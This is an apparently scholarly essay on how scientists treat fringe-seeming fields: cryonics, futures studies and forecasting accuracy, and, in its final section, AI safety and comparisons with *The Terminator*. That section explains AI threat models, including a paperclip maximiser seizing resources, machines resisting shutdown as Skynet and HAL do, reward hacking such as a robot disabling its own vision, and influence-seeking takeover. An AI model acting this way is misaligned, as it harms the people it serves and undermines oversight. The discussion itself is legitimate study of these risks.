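People who doubt that life-extension treatments will arrive in time can pay for cryonics, in which their bodies, or only their heads, are stored in liquid nitrogen after death in the hope that someone will one day revive them. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, argued for it in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). James Bedford, a Californian psychologist, became the first person preserved this way in 1967, and several hundred have followed.

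Cryobiologists study living things at low temperatures and have made it routine to freeze sperm and embryos. They were embarrassed by the similarity between the names "cryobiology" and "cryonics". In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology changed its rules so that its governors, by a two-thirds vote, could refuse or expel anyone who practised or promoted freezing the dead in anticipation of reanimation. The rule was the most literal form of what Gieryn calls expulsion, and it applied even to people whose laboratory work was sound. Biogerontologists had no such rule against de Grey.

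The society took a milder tone in its 2018 position statement. It accepted that what happens to a person's body is a private choice, but called storing it for revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science". Tyndall had treated Genesis much the same way when he called it a poem. In 2014 the society had also made a fellow of Gregory Fahy, a pioneer of organ preservation whose research people interested in cryonics have supported.

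The scientific objections to cryonics have changed with the technique. Ice crystals wreck tissue, so cryonics organisations now try to replace much of the body's water with chemicals that turn to glass as they cool. These chemicals are toxic at the necessary strength and don't reach every part of the brain evenly, and large organs preserved this way tend to crack. Brain cells also begin to deteriorate when blood stops flowing, often hours before the procedure starts. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys in a glassy state for up to 100 days, warmed them and transplanted them successfully. But a human brain is roughly a thousand times as heavy as a rat's kidney, and nobody has revived a whole mammal from such low temperatures.

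Advocates reply that they are betting on techniques that do not exist yet. Doctors can now resuscitate people they would once have pronounced dead, and advocates argue that death is irreversible only when the brain structures that hold memory and personality can no longer be reconstructed. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed that molecular machines would repair frozen patients cell by cell. Advocates say that even a small chance of revival is worth the fee for someone who would otherwise be buried or cremated.

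Cryonics advocates claim only that preserved people might be revived in the future, so the failure to revive anyone today can't refute them. But that doesn't mean the chance of revival is large enough to be worth paying for. Revival also depends on an organisation surviving for perhaps centuries, and in the 1970s nine bodies thawed in a vault at Chatsworth, California, after the money ran out.

Cryonics depends partly on whether the brain's fine structure survives preservation, which researchers can already test. In 2016 and 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded prizes for a rabbit brain and a pig brain in which the connections between cells looked intact under an electron microscope. The researchers first fixed the tissue with glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place. This makes ordinary revival almost impossible, so a person preserved this way would depend on someone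 scanning the brain and running a copy of it on a computer. The animals were also under anaesthetic when the process began, a condition that few cryonics patients could meet.

In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists on whether a preserved brain would still contain its memories. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but there was no consensus on which physical details matter. The median respondent gave a probability of about 40 per cent that some long-term memories could in principle be recovered from a static picture of a brain's structure, and about the same probability that a working computer emulation could be made from a preserved brain. The median predicted dates for the first emulation of a living creature's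 brain were about 2045 for a roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

These numbers are surprisingly high for an idea that a learned society once treated as grounds for expulsion. But the 40 per cent figure summarises opinions about an experiment that nobody has done, and the neuroscientists who answered may have been more interested in preservation than those who did not. Two of the three authors have a stake in the subject, since Kendziorra founded a cryonics company and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of brain preservation. The respondents were also considering well-preserved brains, so their answers cannot be applied to someone whose brain went without blood for hours before cooling began.

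## Futurology becomes foresight

Somebody may yet build a molecular assembler or revive a frozen patient, which would prove that it can be done. People who study the future cannot hope for similar proof, because the year 2050 will be the present by the time anyone can observe it. The only evidence they can offer a sceptic is their record of earlier forecasts, and for a long time few of them checked how those forecasts turned out.

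Futurists also disagreed about their aims. In *The Future of the World*, Andersson distinguishes those who treated the future as a closed subject for science, with definite probabilities, from those who thought it was open and wanted people to choose it.

### A word for a new science

The German scholar Ossip Flechtheim coined "futurology" in 1943, as a refugee teaching in the United States. In *Futurology*, an essay that Alvin Toffler later reprinted, Flechtheim (1972) complained that nineteenth-century scholars had abandoned the future to a "lunatic fringe". He wanted futurologists to use statistics where large numbers of people behave in regular ways, as with population, and reasoned judgement for events that happen only once. He let readers decide whether futurology was a science or only "prescientific", but thought it was not so different from history or political science.

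Flechtheim also had to distinguish forecasting from prophecy. A generation before the First World War, Friedrich Engels predicted a long war of trenches on two fronts, with a Russian defeat and revolution. In 1933 H. G. Wells predicted that a quarrel between Germany and Poland over Danzig would start another world war, and his date was off by only a few months. Flechtheim credited Engels with sound reasoning and suspected that Wells had been lucky. But nobody can tell skill from luck from one success each. That would take a long list of forecasts by both men, including the wrong ones.

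### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the US Air Force, had much more money and influence than Flechtheim. In *Analysis of the Future*, RAND's philosopher-mathematician Olaf Helmer (1967) said that planners were replacing "haphazard intuitive gambles" with sober analysis. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson, 2012) quotes him as promising that people would soon handle political problems as confidently as problems in physics and chemistry.

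The method behind these claims was Delphi, which collects expert opinions by questionnaire so that nobody defers to the most eminent or talkative person in the room. RAND's researchers kept changing the design during its first twenty years, as Daye (2018) describes. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, gave the best-known version, which had four rounds about two months apart:

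1. They asked a panel of experts to list scientific breakthroughs that the world needed and could achieve within fifty years. This produced 49 items.
2. The experts estimated how likely each breakthrough was in each of several periods. From these answers the researchers worked out the year by which each expert thought the chance had reached 50 per cent, and took the median.
3. Where the experts roughly agreed, the researchers told them so and invited objections. On some of the other items they asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it.
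4. They sent round the majority view with the dissenters' reasons, and asked for final estimates.

One question was when some hereditary defects would be corrected by altering genes. The median answer was 1993 at first, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. By the end, the median was 2000 and the middle half ran from 1990 to 2010. Across all the repeated questions in four of the six panels, the spread typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size.

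However, a panel can agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. The median date for the widespread use of drugs to change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The researchers had reworded the question in the meantime and some panel members had changed, so they could not tell how much of the shift came from better reasoning. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported experiments in which the procedure improved group estimates. But these experiments used almanac-style questions with known answers. Some members of a group may have a fair idea of such answers, whereas in 1964 nobody knew when fusion power would arrive.

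The final forecasts look like this from 2026:

| Forecast | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | French doctors reported success in infants with an immune disorder in 2000 |
| A permanent base on the Moon | 1984 | None yet |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No power station yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Nothing close by then |
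| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | None yet |
| A world population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |

The genetic forecast was very good. The space panel seems to have assumed that governments would keep spending as they had during the race to the Moon. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a retrospective for RAND, counts oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the successes. That is generous, since American women could already get the pill in 1964, and the panels had expected translating machines to be in use by 1984.

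Gordon and Helmer were much more modest in the report than Helmer was in public. They did not claim that the forecasts were reliable, admitted that many questions were ambiguous, and noted that 42 of the 82 respondents worked or consulted for RAND. They defended Delphi only as better than the unsystematic guessing that planners were going to do anyway. Gordon (1989) later called most of his early hopes for the field "naive in retrospect".

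### De Jouvenel and the plural

The French political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel took a different approach in *The Art of Conjecture* (1964). He said there are no facts about the future, because facts concern the past. In his view, we can only reason carefully about several possible futures, which he called *futuribles*, and choose among them. Calling this an art made it hard to accuse him of failing at science. But according to Andersson, he also hoped that systematic conjecture would give political science the exactness and persuasive power of the sciences. Tyndall had also claimed both kinds of advantage. The Ford Foundation, which funded de Jouvenel, had wanted studies of how democratic institutions would develop, and it ended its funding in 1967.

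Others objected to forecasting on political grounds. The journalist and peace activist Robert Jungk compared the American forecasters to cowboys. Critics disliked Delphi in particular, Andersson writes, because forecasters used it to estimate the probability of nuclear war without questioning whether war was desirable. This was unfair to the 1964 study, in which one panel assessed 42 proposals for preventing war, and Gordon and Helmer called even a 20 per cent chance of war intolerable. Jungk and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung also objected that governments, armed forces and large companies paid for at least four-fifths of the work. This was a better complaint, because whoever pays for a forecast usually chooses the questions.

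The critics founded the World Futures Studies Federation in 1972 at a conference in Bucharest hosted by Nicolae Ceauşescu's government. They insisted on the "s" in "futures" because they thought more than one future was possible. A Communist Party representative stood up to object, since party doctrine allowed only one. The federation kept the "s" and adopted its statutes at UNESCO in Paris the next year. It admitted futurists with very different views, but RAND's group never joined.

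### Scenarios

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, made scenarios famous. A scenario is a consistent story about how the future might develop, and planners normally write several. In one common procedure, they start with a decision, such as whether a port should build a new terminal, and list whatever could affect it. Anything that seems almost certain goes into every story. From the rest, they pick the two most important uncertainties, such as whether trade stays free and whether shipping fuel stays cheap. Combining the two outcomes of each gives four possible worlds. The planners write a history of how each world came about, consider how the terminal would do in it, and choose early signs that would show which world was approaching.

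Practitioners have a good mathematical reason to say that scenarios are not predictions. A detailed scenario, like de Grey's plan with its seven repairs, is much less likely to come true as a whole than any one of its parts. Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote in *The Year 2000* (1967) that their "surprise-free" projection might be the most likely of a thousand possibilities and still have less than a one in a hundred chance. It would be unreasonable to fault a planner because three of his four scenarios did not happen.

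But the same book listed one hundred technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, discusses a 2002 assessment in which eight experts judged about 45 per cent of these forecasts accurate. They rated the forecasts on business computers and satellite broadcasting highly, but not the one on human hibernation. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. They also listed less likely innovations, some with odds as good as five to one, or 83 per cent. Muehlhauser infers that Kahn and Wiener gave each item on the first list a probability above 83 per cent, and so were hugely overconfident.

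The defence therefore works for the individual stories but not for the assumptions they all share. Those assumptions are predictions, and if they are wrong, all four scenarios are useless. A set of stories can also be so broad that any outcome resembles one of them, which is the fault Popper found in Adler's psychology. Planners can avoid this by writing down beforehand which outcomes would fit none of the stories.

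Some argue that scenarios should be judged by whether they improve decisions. They usually cite Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack's team described a sharp rise in oil prices before the one in 1973. This may have helped Shell's managers react faster than their rivals, but much of the evidence comes from Shell's own planners, and companies seldom publicise scenarios that misled them.

### *The Limits to Growth*

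*The Limits to Growth* (1972) provoked the field's biggest public dispute. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the standard run, industry grows by reinvesting its output until resources become scarce. Extracting them then takes more of that output, which leaves less to reinvest. Industrial output falls, food production follows, and population declines before 2100. When the modellers doubled the resources, growth went on longer and pollution caused the collapse. They avoided a collapse only in runs where they assumed that people deliberately stopped the growth of population and industry.

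*The Limits to Growth* presented its results as general patterns of behaviour, not predictions for particular years. Readers still saw computer-drawn curves with dates along the bottom.

In 1973 a group at Sussex University's Science Policy Research Unit, who did forecasting themselves, replied with *Thinking about the Future*, published in America as *Models of Doom*. They complained that the data were thin, that the model left out how high prices encourage people to find substitutes, and that its pessimistic conclusions followed from pessimistic assumptions. One chapter was called "Malthus with a computer". When they changed the model so that technology improved the supply of resources and the control of pollution by one or two per cent a year, the collapse was postponed indefinitely. The MIT team answered that no such improvement could continue for ever on a finite planet, and that the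 two groups had different ideas about human nature.

The Sussex group showed that nobody could use World3 to predict whether collapse was coming, because the result depended on an unknown rate of technical progress. They did not show that progress would be fast enough to prevent collapse. The dispute also shows the advantage of a formal model. Because the MIT team had written down their assumptions, hostile colleagues could change one and see what happened, which nobody could do with the intuitions of a Delphi panel.

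The model has matched later data better than its reputation suggests. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data fitted the standard run fairly well, and Gaya Herrington found in 2021 that recent data were close to several of the scenarios. But the scenarios mostly diverge after about 2020, so a good fit before then is weak evidence for any of them.

### A profession

By this time futurists had journals, including *Futures*, and universities were starting to train them. The University of Houston at Clear Lake began a master's programme in the 1970s, and the University of Hawaii set up a research centre. The Association of Professional Futurists was founded in 2002. Its 2016 competency model lists six skills, but not a record of accurate forecasts. The skills are framing a problem, scanning for signs of change, "futuring" (working out alternatives), visioning, designing and adapting.

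Most practitioners had dropped the word "futurology" by then. SF Encyclopedia's *Futures Studies* links the older names to the hope, weakened by repeated failures, of using mathematics to predict the future accurately. Governments tend to prefer "foresight", which suggests preparation rather than prediction. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, Singapore opened its Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009, and the European Commission has published foresight reports since 2020.

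Official standing is easy to lose, however. In August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence announced the closure of the group that wrote *Global Trends*, a long-range report issued every four years, and said its latest draft promoted a political agenda. The dispute was not about the report's forecasting record.

### Keeping score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock thinks forecasters should have such a record. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Researchers often grade such estimates with the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, this is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if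 it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25, so a forecaster cannot do well by being vague.

On average, Tetlock's experts did little better than if they had given every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst, particularly on long-range questions in their own field. Tetlock also found that after experts worked through several detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave to the alternatives added up to well over 100 per cent, because each scenario had come to seem more plausible.

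Tetlock's later results were more encouraging. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament, and his team of volunteers beat the other university teams so clearly that the agency dropped those teams after two years. The best 2 per cent of his volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, mostly stayed accurate from one year to the next, which luck would not explain. A short course in probability and working in teams both improved forecasts. But most questions closed within a year, and Tetlock doubts that anyone can forecast political events ten years ahead, except the obvious ones.

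Foresight professionals reply that this is why they don't compete. They work on distant and badly defined questions, and want to draw attention to possibilities that nobody has thought to ask about. That fairly describes the purpose of scenarios, but it doesn't excuse the definite claims that futurists also make. Some futurists accept this. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), the futurist Andy Hines graded 107 assumptions about 2025 that his team had made about fifteen years earlier. The assumptions were meant as a framework for other forecasts, but he acknowledged that they were forecasts too. He was grading his own work, and one of his grades, "coming soon", was itself a prediction. The deadline has now passed, so somebody else could grade the assumptions properly.

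Tetlock and Peter Scoblic proposed a compromise in 2020. Planners would write scenarios as before, then derive short-term questions from each and have forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers. The actual answers would show which scenario was becoming more likely. Some scenario writers now publish dated forecasts with their scenarios. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, includes both.

Scoring has also revealed errors by good forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and included some questions that could be checked sooner. The superforecasters gave about a 2 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9 per cent. One did so in July 2025. Among many forecasts, some events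 given a 2 per cent chance will occur, but both groups also underestimated AI progress on several other tests.

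## AI safety and the Terminator, 2000 to 2022

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, here mainly catastrophic harm from very capable ones. It had almost no academic standing in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute. Most people, however, had already seen a film about dangerous AI, *The Terminator* (1984). In it, a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, then sends an android back in time to kill the mother of a resistance leader. Researchers in the new field spent much of the next two decades explaining how their concerns differed from the film's plot.

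### Paperclips and Skynet

In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard example of the danger AI safety researchers had in mind, which Eden (2016) quotes in *The Singularity Controversy*. A well-meaning team builds a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any person, and by mistake gives it the supreme goal of making paperclips. The machine turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. People are an obstacle because they use materials it needs and might switch it off, which would stop it making paperclips. Later writers used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that machines with very different goals would have the same reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. The argument assumes that somebody can build such a capable machine, and that its goal leaves out something people care about. Critics dispute both assumptions,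 but neither requires the machine to be conscious, hate people or have a robot body.

Skynet resembles Bostrom's machine in some ways. A character in the first film says it "saw all people as a threat", not just the enemy. In the sequel, its operators try to pull the plug, and it fires missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. A defence system with a badly specified goal might do something similar. But Skynet becomes self-aware at a precise minute and then fights a long war that humans have a fair chance of winning, whereas Yudkowsky expected a hostile superintelligence to win at once.

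### The "Terminator centre"

In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The university's announcement mentioned biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as well as AI. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* included a picture of the Terminator and an explanation of Skynet. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said that the centre would, "believe it or not", study robots taking over the world. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* collected six such headlines. One called the project a "Terminator centre".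 Another told readers that they were more likely to die from robots than from cancer, though Tallinn had said only that he felt this about himself in his pessimistic moments.

The university's own announcement had linked the subject to science fiction. It began with the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and mentioned that he later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Price seems to have expected the ridicule. He told reporters that people tended to regard the subject as "a flakey concern", according to Newshub's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, and he argued that if the risks were real, keeping them outside serious research for sociological reasons would add to the danger. He hoped that Cambridge would lend the subject its respectability, as NASA's panel later hoped to do for UAP. Price compared our possible future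 to that of gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment and not because people are hostile to them, but none of the six headlines mentioned this comparison.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit, published an open letter signed by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers. They asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. CNET reported in its headline that experts had signed the letter to protect mankind from machines. *Popular Science* then asked who would protect mankind from its "willfully ignorant journalists", and *An open letter to everyone tricked into fearing AI* (Payne, 2015) repeated the line on a robotics website. That July the institute published a second letter, this time about killer robots, whose signatories warned that autonomous weapons would become cheap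 enough for terrorists and dictators to obtain. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have mistaken the two letters for a single campaign against the Terminator.

American defence officials mentioned the film without embarrassment. In 2016, General Paul Selva of the Joint Chiefs of Staff spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", and Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" (Reynolds, 2023). The comparison doesn't seem to have hurt either man, presumably because nobody doubted that the Pentagon was a serious institution.

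### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known dismissal of AI safety in an early 2015 interview, available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, he said, but working on that now was not productive. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference a year later.

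Ng claimed that the danger was very distant and that nobody could usefully work on it yet. He based the first claim on translation programs, which had been trained on far more Chinese and English than any person could read in a lifetime but still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human learning must work differently and that AI would need new ideas. This was reasonable in 2015, but it gave no way to judge whether those ideas would take ten years or three hundred.

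Ng had no comparable argument for the second claim, and the joke made this easy to miss. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a LessWrong discussion of his remarks, a reader pointed out that he had picked a problem that would be absurd to work on until several other things had happened. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, later compared AI development to a project to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. His comparison is closer to the facts, because many companies, including Ng's employer, were trying to build more capable AI, while nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars.

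Ng also said that he saw no path for software to "turn evil", and that most people he talked to did not think software was on the way to consciousness. Both points are compatible with Bostrom's worry about an AI built to make paperclips, which does not require the AI to be evil or conscious.

### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky had complained about this sort of confusion for years. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces its title phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) says that when he introduced the subject of advanced AI, people's first response more than half the time was to ask whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

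He thought these people treated *The Terminator* as a historical case from which one might learn something. He did not think they believed the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. But they would ask whether building a very smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone they might use to ask about a real war on Alpha Centauri.

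Yudkowsky's main objection was that storytellers have to settle every detail and can't write "I don't know". He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent. Like one of Kahn's scenarios, a story with every detail settled is very unlikely to come true as a whole. Anyone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has therefore picked one of an enormous number of possibilities without evidence to justify the choice. Storytellers also choose what is fun to watch, and Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. A conversation that begins with robot armies tends to be about who would win, but Yudkowsky wanted to discuss what kinds of mind people might build.

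Yudkowsky admitted that he, too, had argued from fiction as if it were fact. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he indignantly replied that the man had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the man was fictional.

This is a good argument, and it works against sceptics as well as believers. If a film is no evidence that machines will attack us, its silliness is no evidence that they won't. But a sceptic can also use the argument against AI safety, since nobody has seen a paperclip maximiser either. Bostrom's defence is that the story illustrates an argument he could also make without it. Readers who remember the paperclips but forget that argument are relying on a story, much like the people who annoyed Yudkowsky.

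### Competence and malice

Some people who warned about AI also distanced themselves from the film by saying that the danger lay in a machine's competence rather than malice. Hawking put it in roughly those words in 2015. Russell had given a technical version in 2014, arguing that a system optimising something that depends on only some of the variables in a situation will often push the others to extreme values, and one of them may be something we care about. For example, a car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible has no reason to slow down for pedestrians.

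Eden used the distinction to separate scientific hypotheses about superintelligence from what he called "pulp" ones. He wrote that nearly all careful authors rejected the robot uprising, and that critics kept attacking film plots instead of what these authors had written. People hunted the sea mink to extinction without setting out to, and a superintelligence might destroy a city in its way as we destroy an anthill to build a motorway. He also complained about articles illustrated with Schwarzenegger's cyborg face. Yudkowsky made the same complaint in a 2018 interview and said that people on every side of the argument were annoyed with journalists for doing this.

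Eden did approve of some fiction, however. He praised *2001* and *Ex Machina* for their subtler and more rational machines, and recommended *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* as a better guide to the danger than *The Terminator*. He was trying to replace a bad story with a better one, which is probably more realistic than asking people to think about the future without stories.

### A robot with a mop

The most successful attempt at separation hardly mentioned films or superintelligence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote as machine-learning researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought that talk of extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that one could discuss accidents without it. By accidents they meant harmful behaviour that results when designers specify the wrong objective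 or make mistakes in training. They described five research problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Avoiding reward hacking. If the robot earns its reward by seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight. It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, without asking somebody about every object.
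- Safe exploration. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift. Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The vase example shows how hard these problems are. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking vases, but nobody can list every other kind of damage it could do. Penalising any change from the room's original state would make the robot resist changes made by other people too. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm if the robot is already carrying a heavy box. The designer could also limit the robot's influence, measured by how much information its actions could convey to its surroundings. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes would count as a single bit,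 because it is either pressed or not. A limit on influence might even lead the robot to smash the vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

This was a good answer to Ng's claim that nobody could work on the problem productively, because one researcher could propose a formula for side effects and another could find a case in which it failed. Amodei and colleagues still had the larger worry. They cited Bostrom's book on superintelligence and expected their problems to matter more as AI became more capable. The vase is an example of Russell's neglected variables, and the paperclip story has the same structure, with the whole Earth in place of the vase. Amodei and colleagues, like Tyndall, were not being dishonest when they chose which side of their subject to show.

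### The price of respectability

The approach had a drawback. Four years later, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested this was partly because most of the relevant work also applied to smaller problems, so researchers tended to explain it in those terms. They did not object to this, but it meant that a newcomer could read much of the technical literature without learning why some of the researchers had started the work.

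They also blamed science fiction. The idea of existential risk from AI had first become popular in fiction, they wrote, and press reports that drew on that fiction were "a deterrent for some academics". They listed association with science fiction, alarmism, politicisation and secrecy as things that might keep people from dealing with the danger in time. Price had made much the same point in Cambridge.

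Critch and Krueger worked in university AI laboratories, so they probably knew people who had been put off, but they gave no evidence of how many. Establishing that would require letters, interviews or a survey, as it would for the geologists whom Velikovsky supposedly frightened away from studying impacts. They cited a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 48 per cent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI and 12 per cent wanted less. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about a fifth of the researchers contacted replied, but the result resembles Sturrock's survey of astronomers, who were more open to studying UFOs than their public statements suggested.

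### Three hundred stories

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, at a sister centre in Cambridge, published an analysis of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines. They sorted the hopes and fears in these works into four pairs. The hope of living much longer went with the fear of ceasing to be human, and the hope of a life without work went with the fear of becoming useless. The hope that machines would satisfy people's desires went with the fear that humans would no longer need one another. The Terminator fits only the fourth pair, the hope of using machines to dominate others and the fear that the machines would rise up.

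With Kate Coughlan, they then described all eight possibilities to a representative sample of 1,078 British adults. Only two, easier lives and longer lives, produced more excitement than concern. Many respondents also felt that they had no control over how AI developed. The Royal Society had worked with the Cambridge researchers on workshops about such stories. It concluded in its 2018 report that the portrayals best known in the English-speaking world tended to be extreme and relied heavily on humanlike machines, and that this could mislead public debate.

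The survey showed what frightened people, but it could not show that films had caused the fear, because nobody compared people who had seen the films with people who hadn't. The Royal Society's conclusion was also awkward for AI safety. Supporters could use it to complain about robot pictures, but critics could also use it to argue that films were why the public worried about machines taking over.

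### "AI Risk is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not"

On a podcast in March 2021, the journalist Matthew Yglesias interviewed Kelsey Piper, who wrote about AI risk for Vox. He played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was real. Piper said that it did not look much like *Terminator*, and that crazy science fiction in which robots come to loathe humanity had damaged work on the problem. She preferred a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris.

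A blogger called skluug argued that this answer was wrong in a 2022 essay with the title above. People write stories about rogue AI, skluug argued, for the same reasons that researchers worry about it: we may build machines more powerful than ourselves, and they may not share our goals. Critics also misdescribe the films. Skynet acts to protect itself, and HAL, the computer in *2001*, turns on its crew because they plan to disconnect it. Both are examples of instrumental convergence. Critics who object to spontaneous hatred may be thinking of *The Matrix*. Skluug was right about this, and Eden was wrong to call Skynet malevolent and praise *2001* for its more rational machine.

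The essay also gave an example of what the denials could lead to. The Vox journalist Dylan Matthews had written an article arguing that an AI disaster would not look like the Terminator. The article described a scenario by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took this to mean that the systems would be very persuasive. Christiano replied that he had meant power in general, including control of the military, and that this scenario was more like *Terminator*.

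skluug's main charge was that people denied the resemblance because they did not want to sound crazy. This was dishonest, the essay argued, and also unlikely to work. People find the plot silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity, so it doesn't help to say that the real danger is nothing like that and then describe a machine exterminating humanity. skluug thought that films could even help, and quoted the philosopher Toby Ord on how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* had built support for asteroid defence. But those films came out in 1998, four years after astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter. Film-makers had no such event to remind audiences of in the case of AI.

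Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in the field discussed their work, made several good objections. Officials and engineers often decide within a minute whether an idea deserves attention, and they may suspect that anyone who mentions the film got the worry from it. Viewers also learn the wrong lessons from the film, because the danger in it comes from androids and most of its length is spent on fights that humans can win. skluug conceded that "fundamentally dishonest" had been too strong, since whether one thing is like another depends on which features matter.

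skluug had also claimed that Yudkowsky and Christiano between them represented the field fairly well. Sam Clarke and two colleagues had surveyed prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and their results did not support this. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of five scenarios then was. The two most like *Terminator*, a takeover by a superintelligence and Christiano's influence-seeking systems, got an average of 16 per cent each. The other three got between 15 and 18 per cent each. They were a slower disaster in which AI systems do their jobs too well, deliberate misuse, and a war between humans that AI makes worse. On average, then, these researchers thought there was about a one in three chance that a catastrophe would resemble the film. skluug accepted the correction. The figures don't support the title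 of the essay, but they are hardly a reason to tell a journalist that the real danger is nothing like *Terminator*.

Yglesias took skluug's side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, partly because he had seen both films dozens of times. He recommended answering the question with "Basically!" and then explaining that the worry was about Skynet's decision to attack, which happens offscreen, rather than androids with shotguns. He also thought the series was right about politics. In the second film the heroes blow up the company developing Skynet, and in the third they learn that this has only delayed it, because armed forces that fear their rivals will keep building such systems. If one country alone banned the research, it would be disarming unilaterally, as Drexler had said about assemblers.

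Yglesias also made a weaker argument. Researchers who thought the danger imaginary also disliked the films, and he took this as good evidence that those who thought it real should embrace them. But both groups could have good reason to dislike a film that makes people afraid of androids. He admitted he was not sure whether it mattered if the public understood the problem at all. skluug's readers knew no more about what worked. One said the comparison had only made the danger feel more real to the people he talked to, others were sure it put professionals off, and another suggested testing it on focus groups.

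## The science-fiction charge against AI safety since 2023

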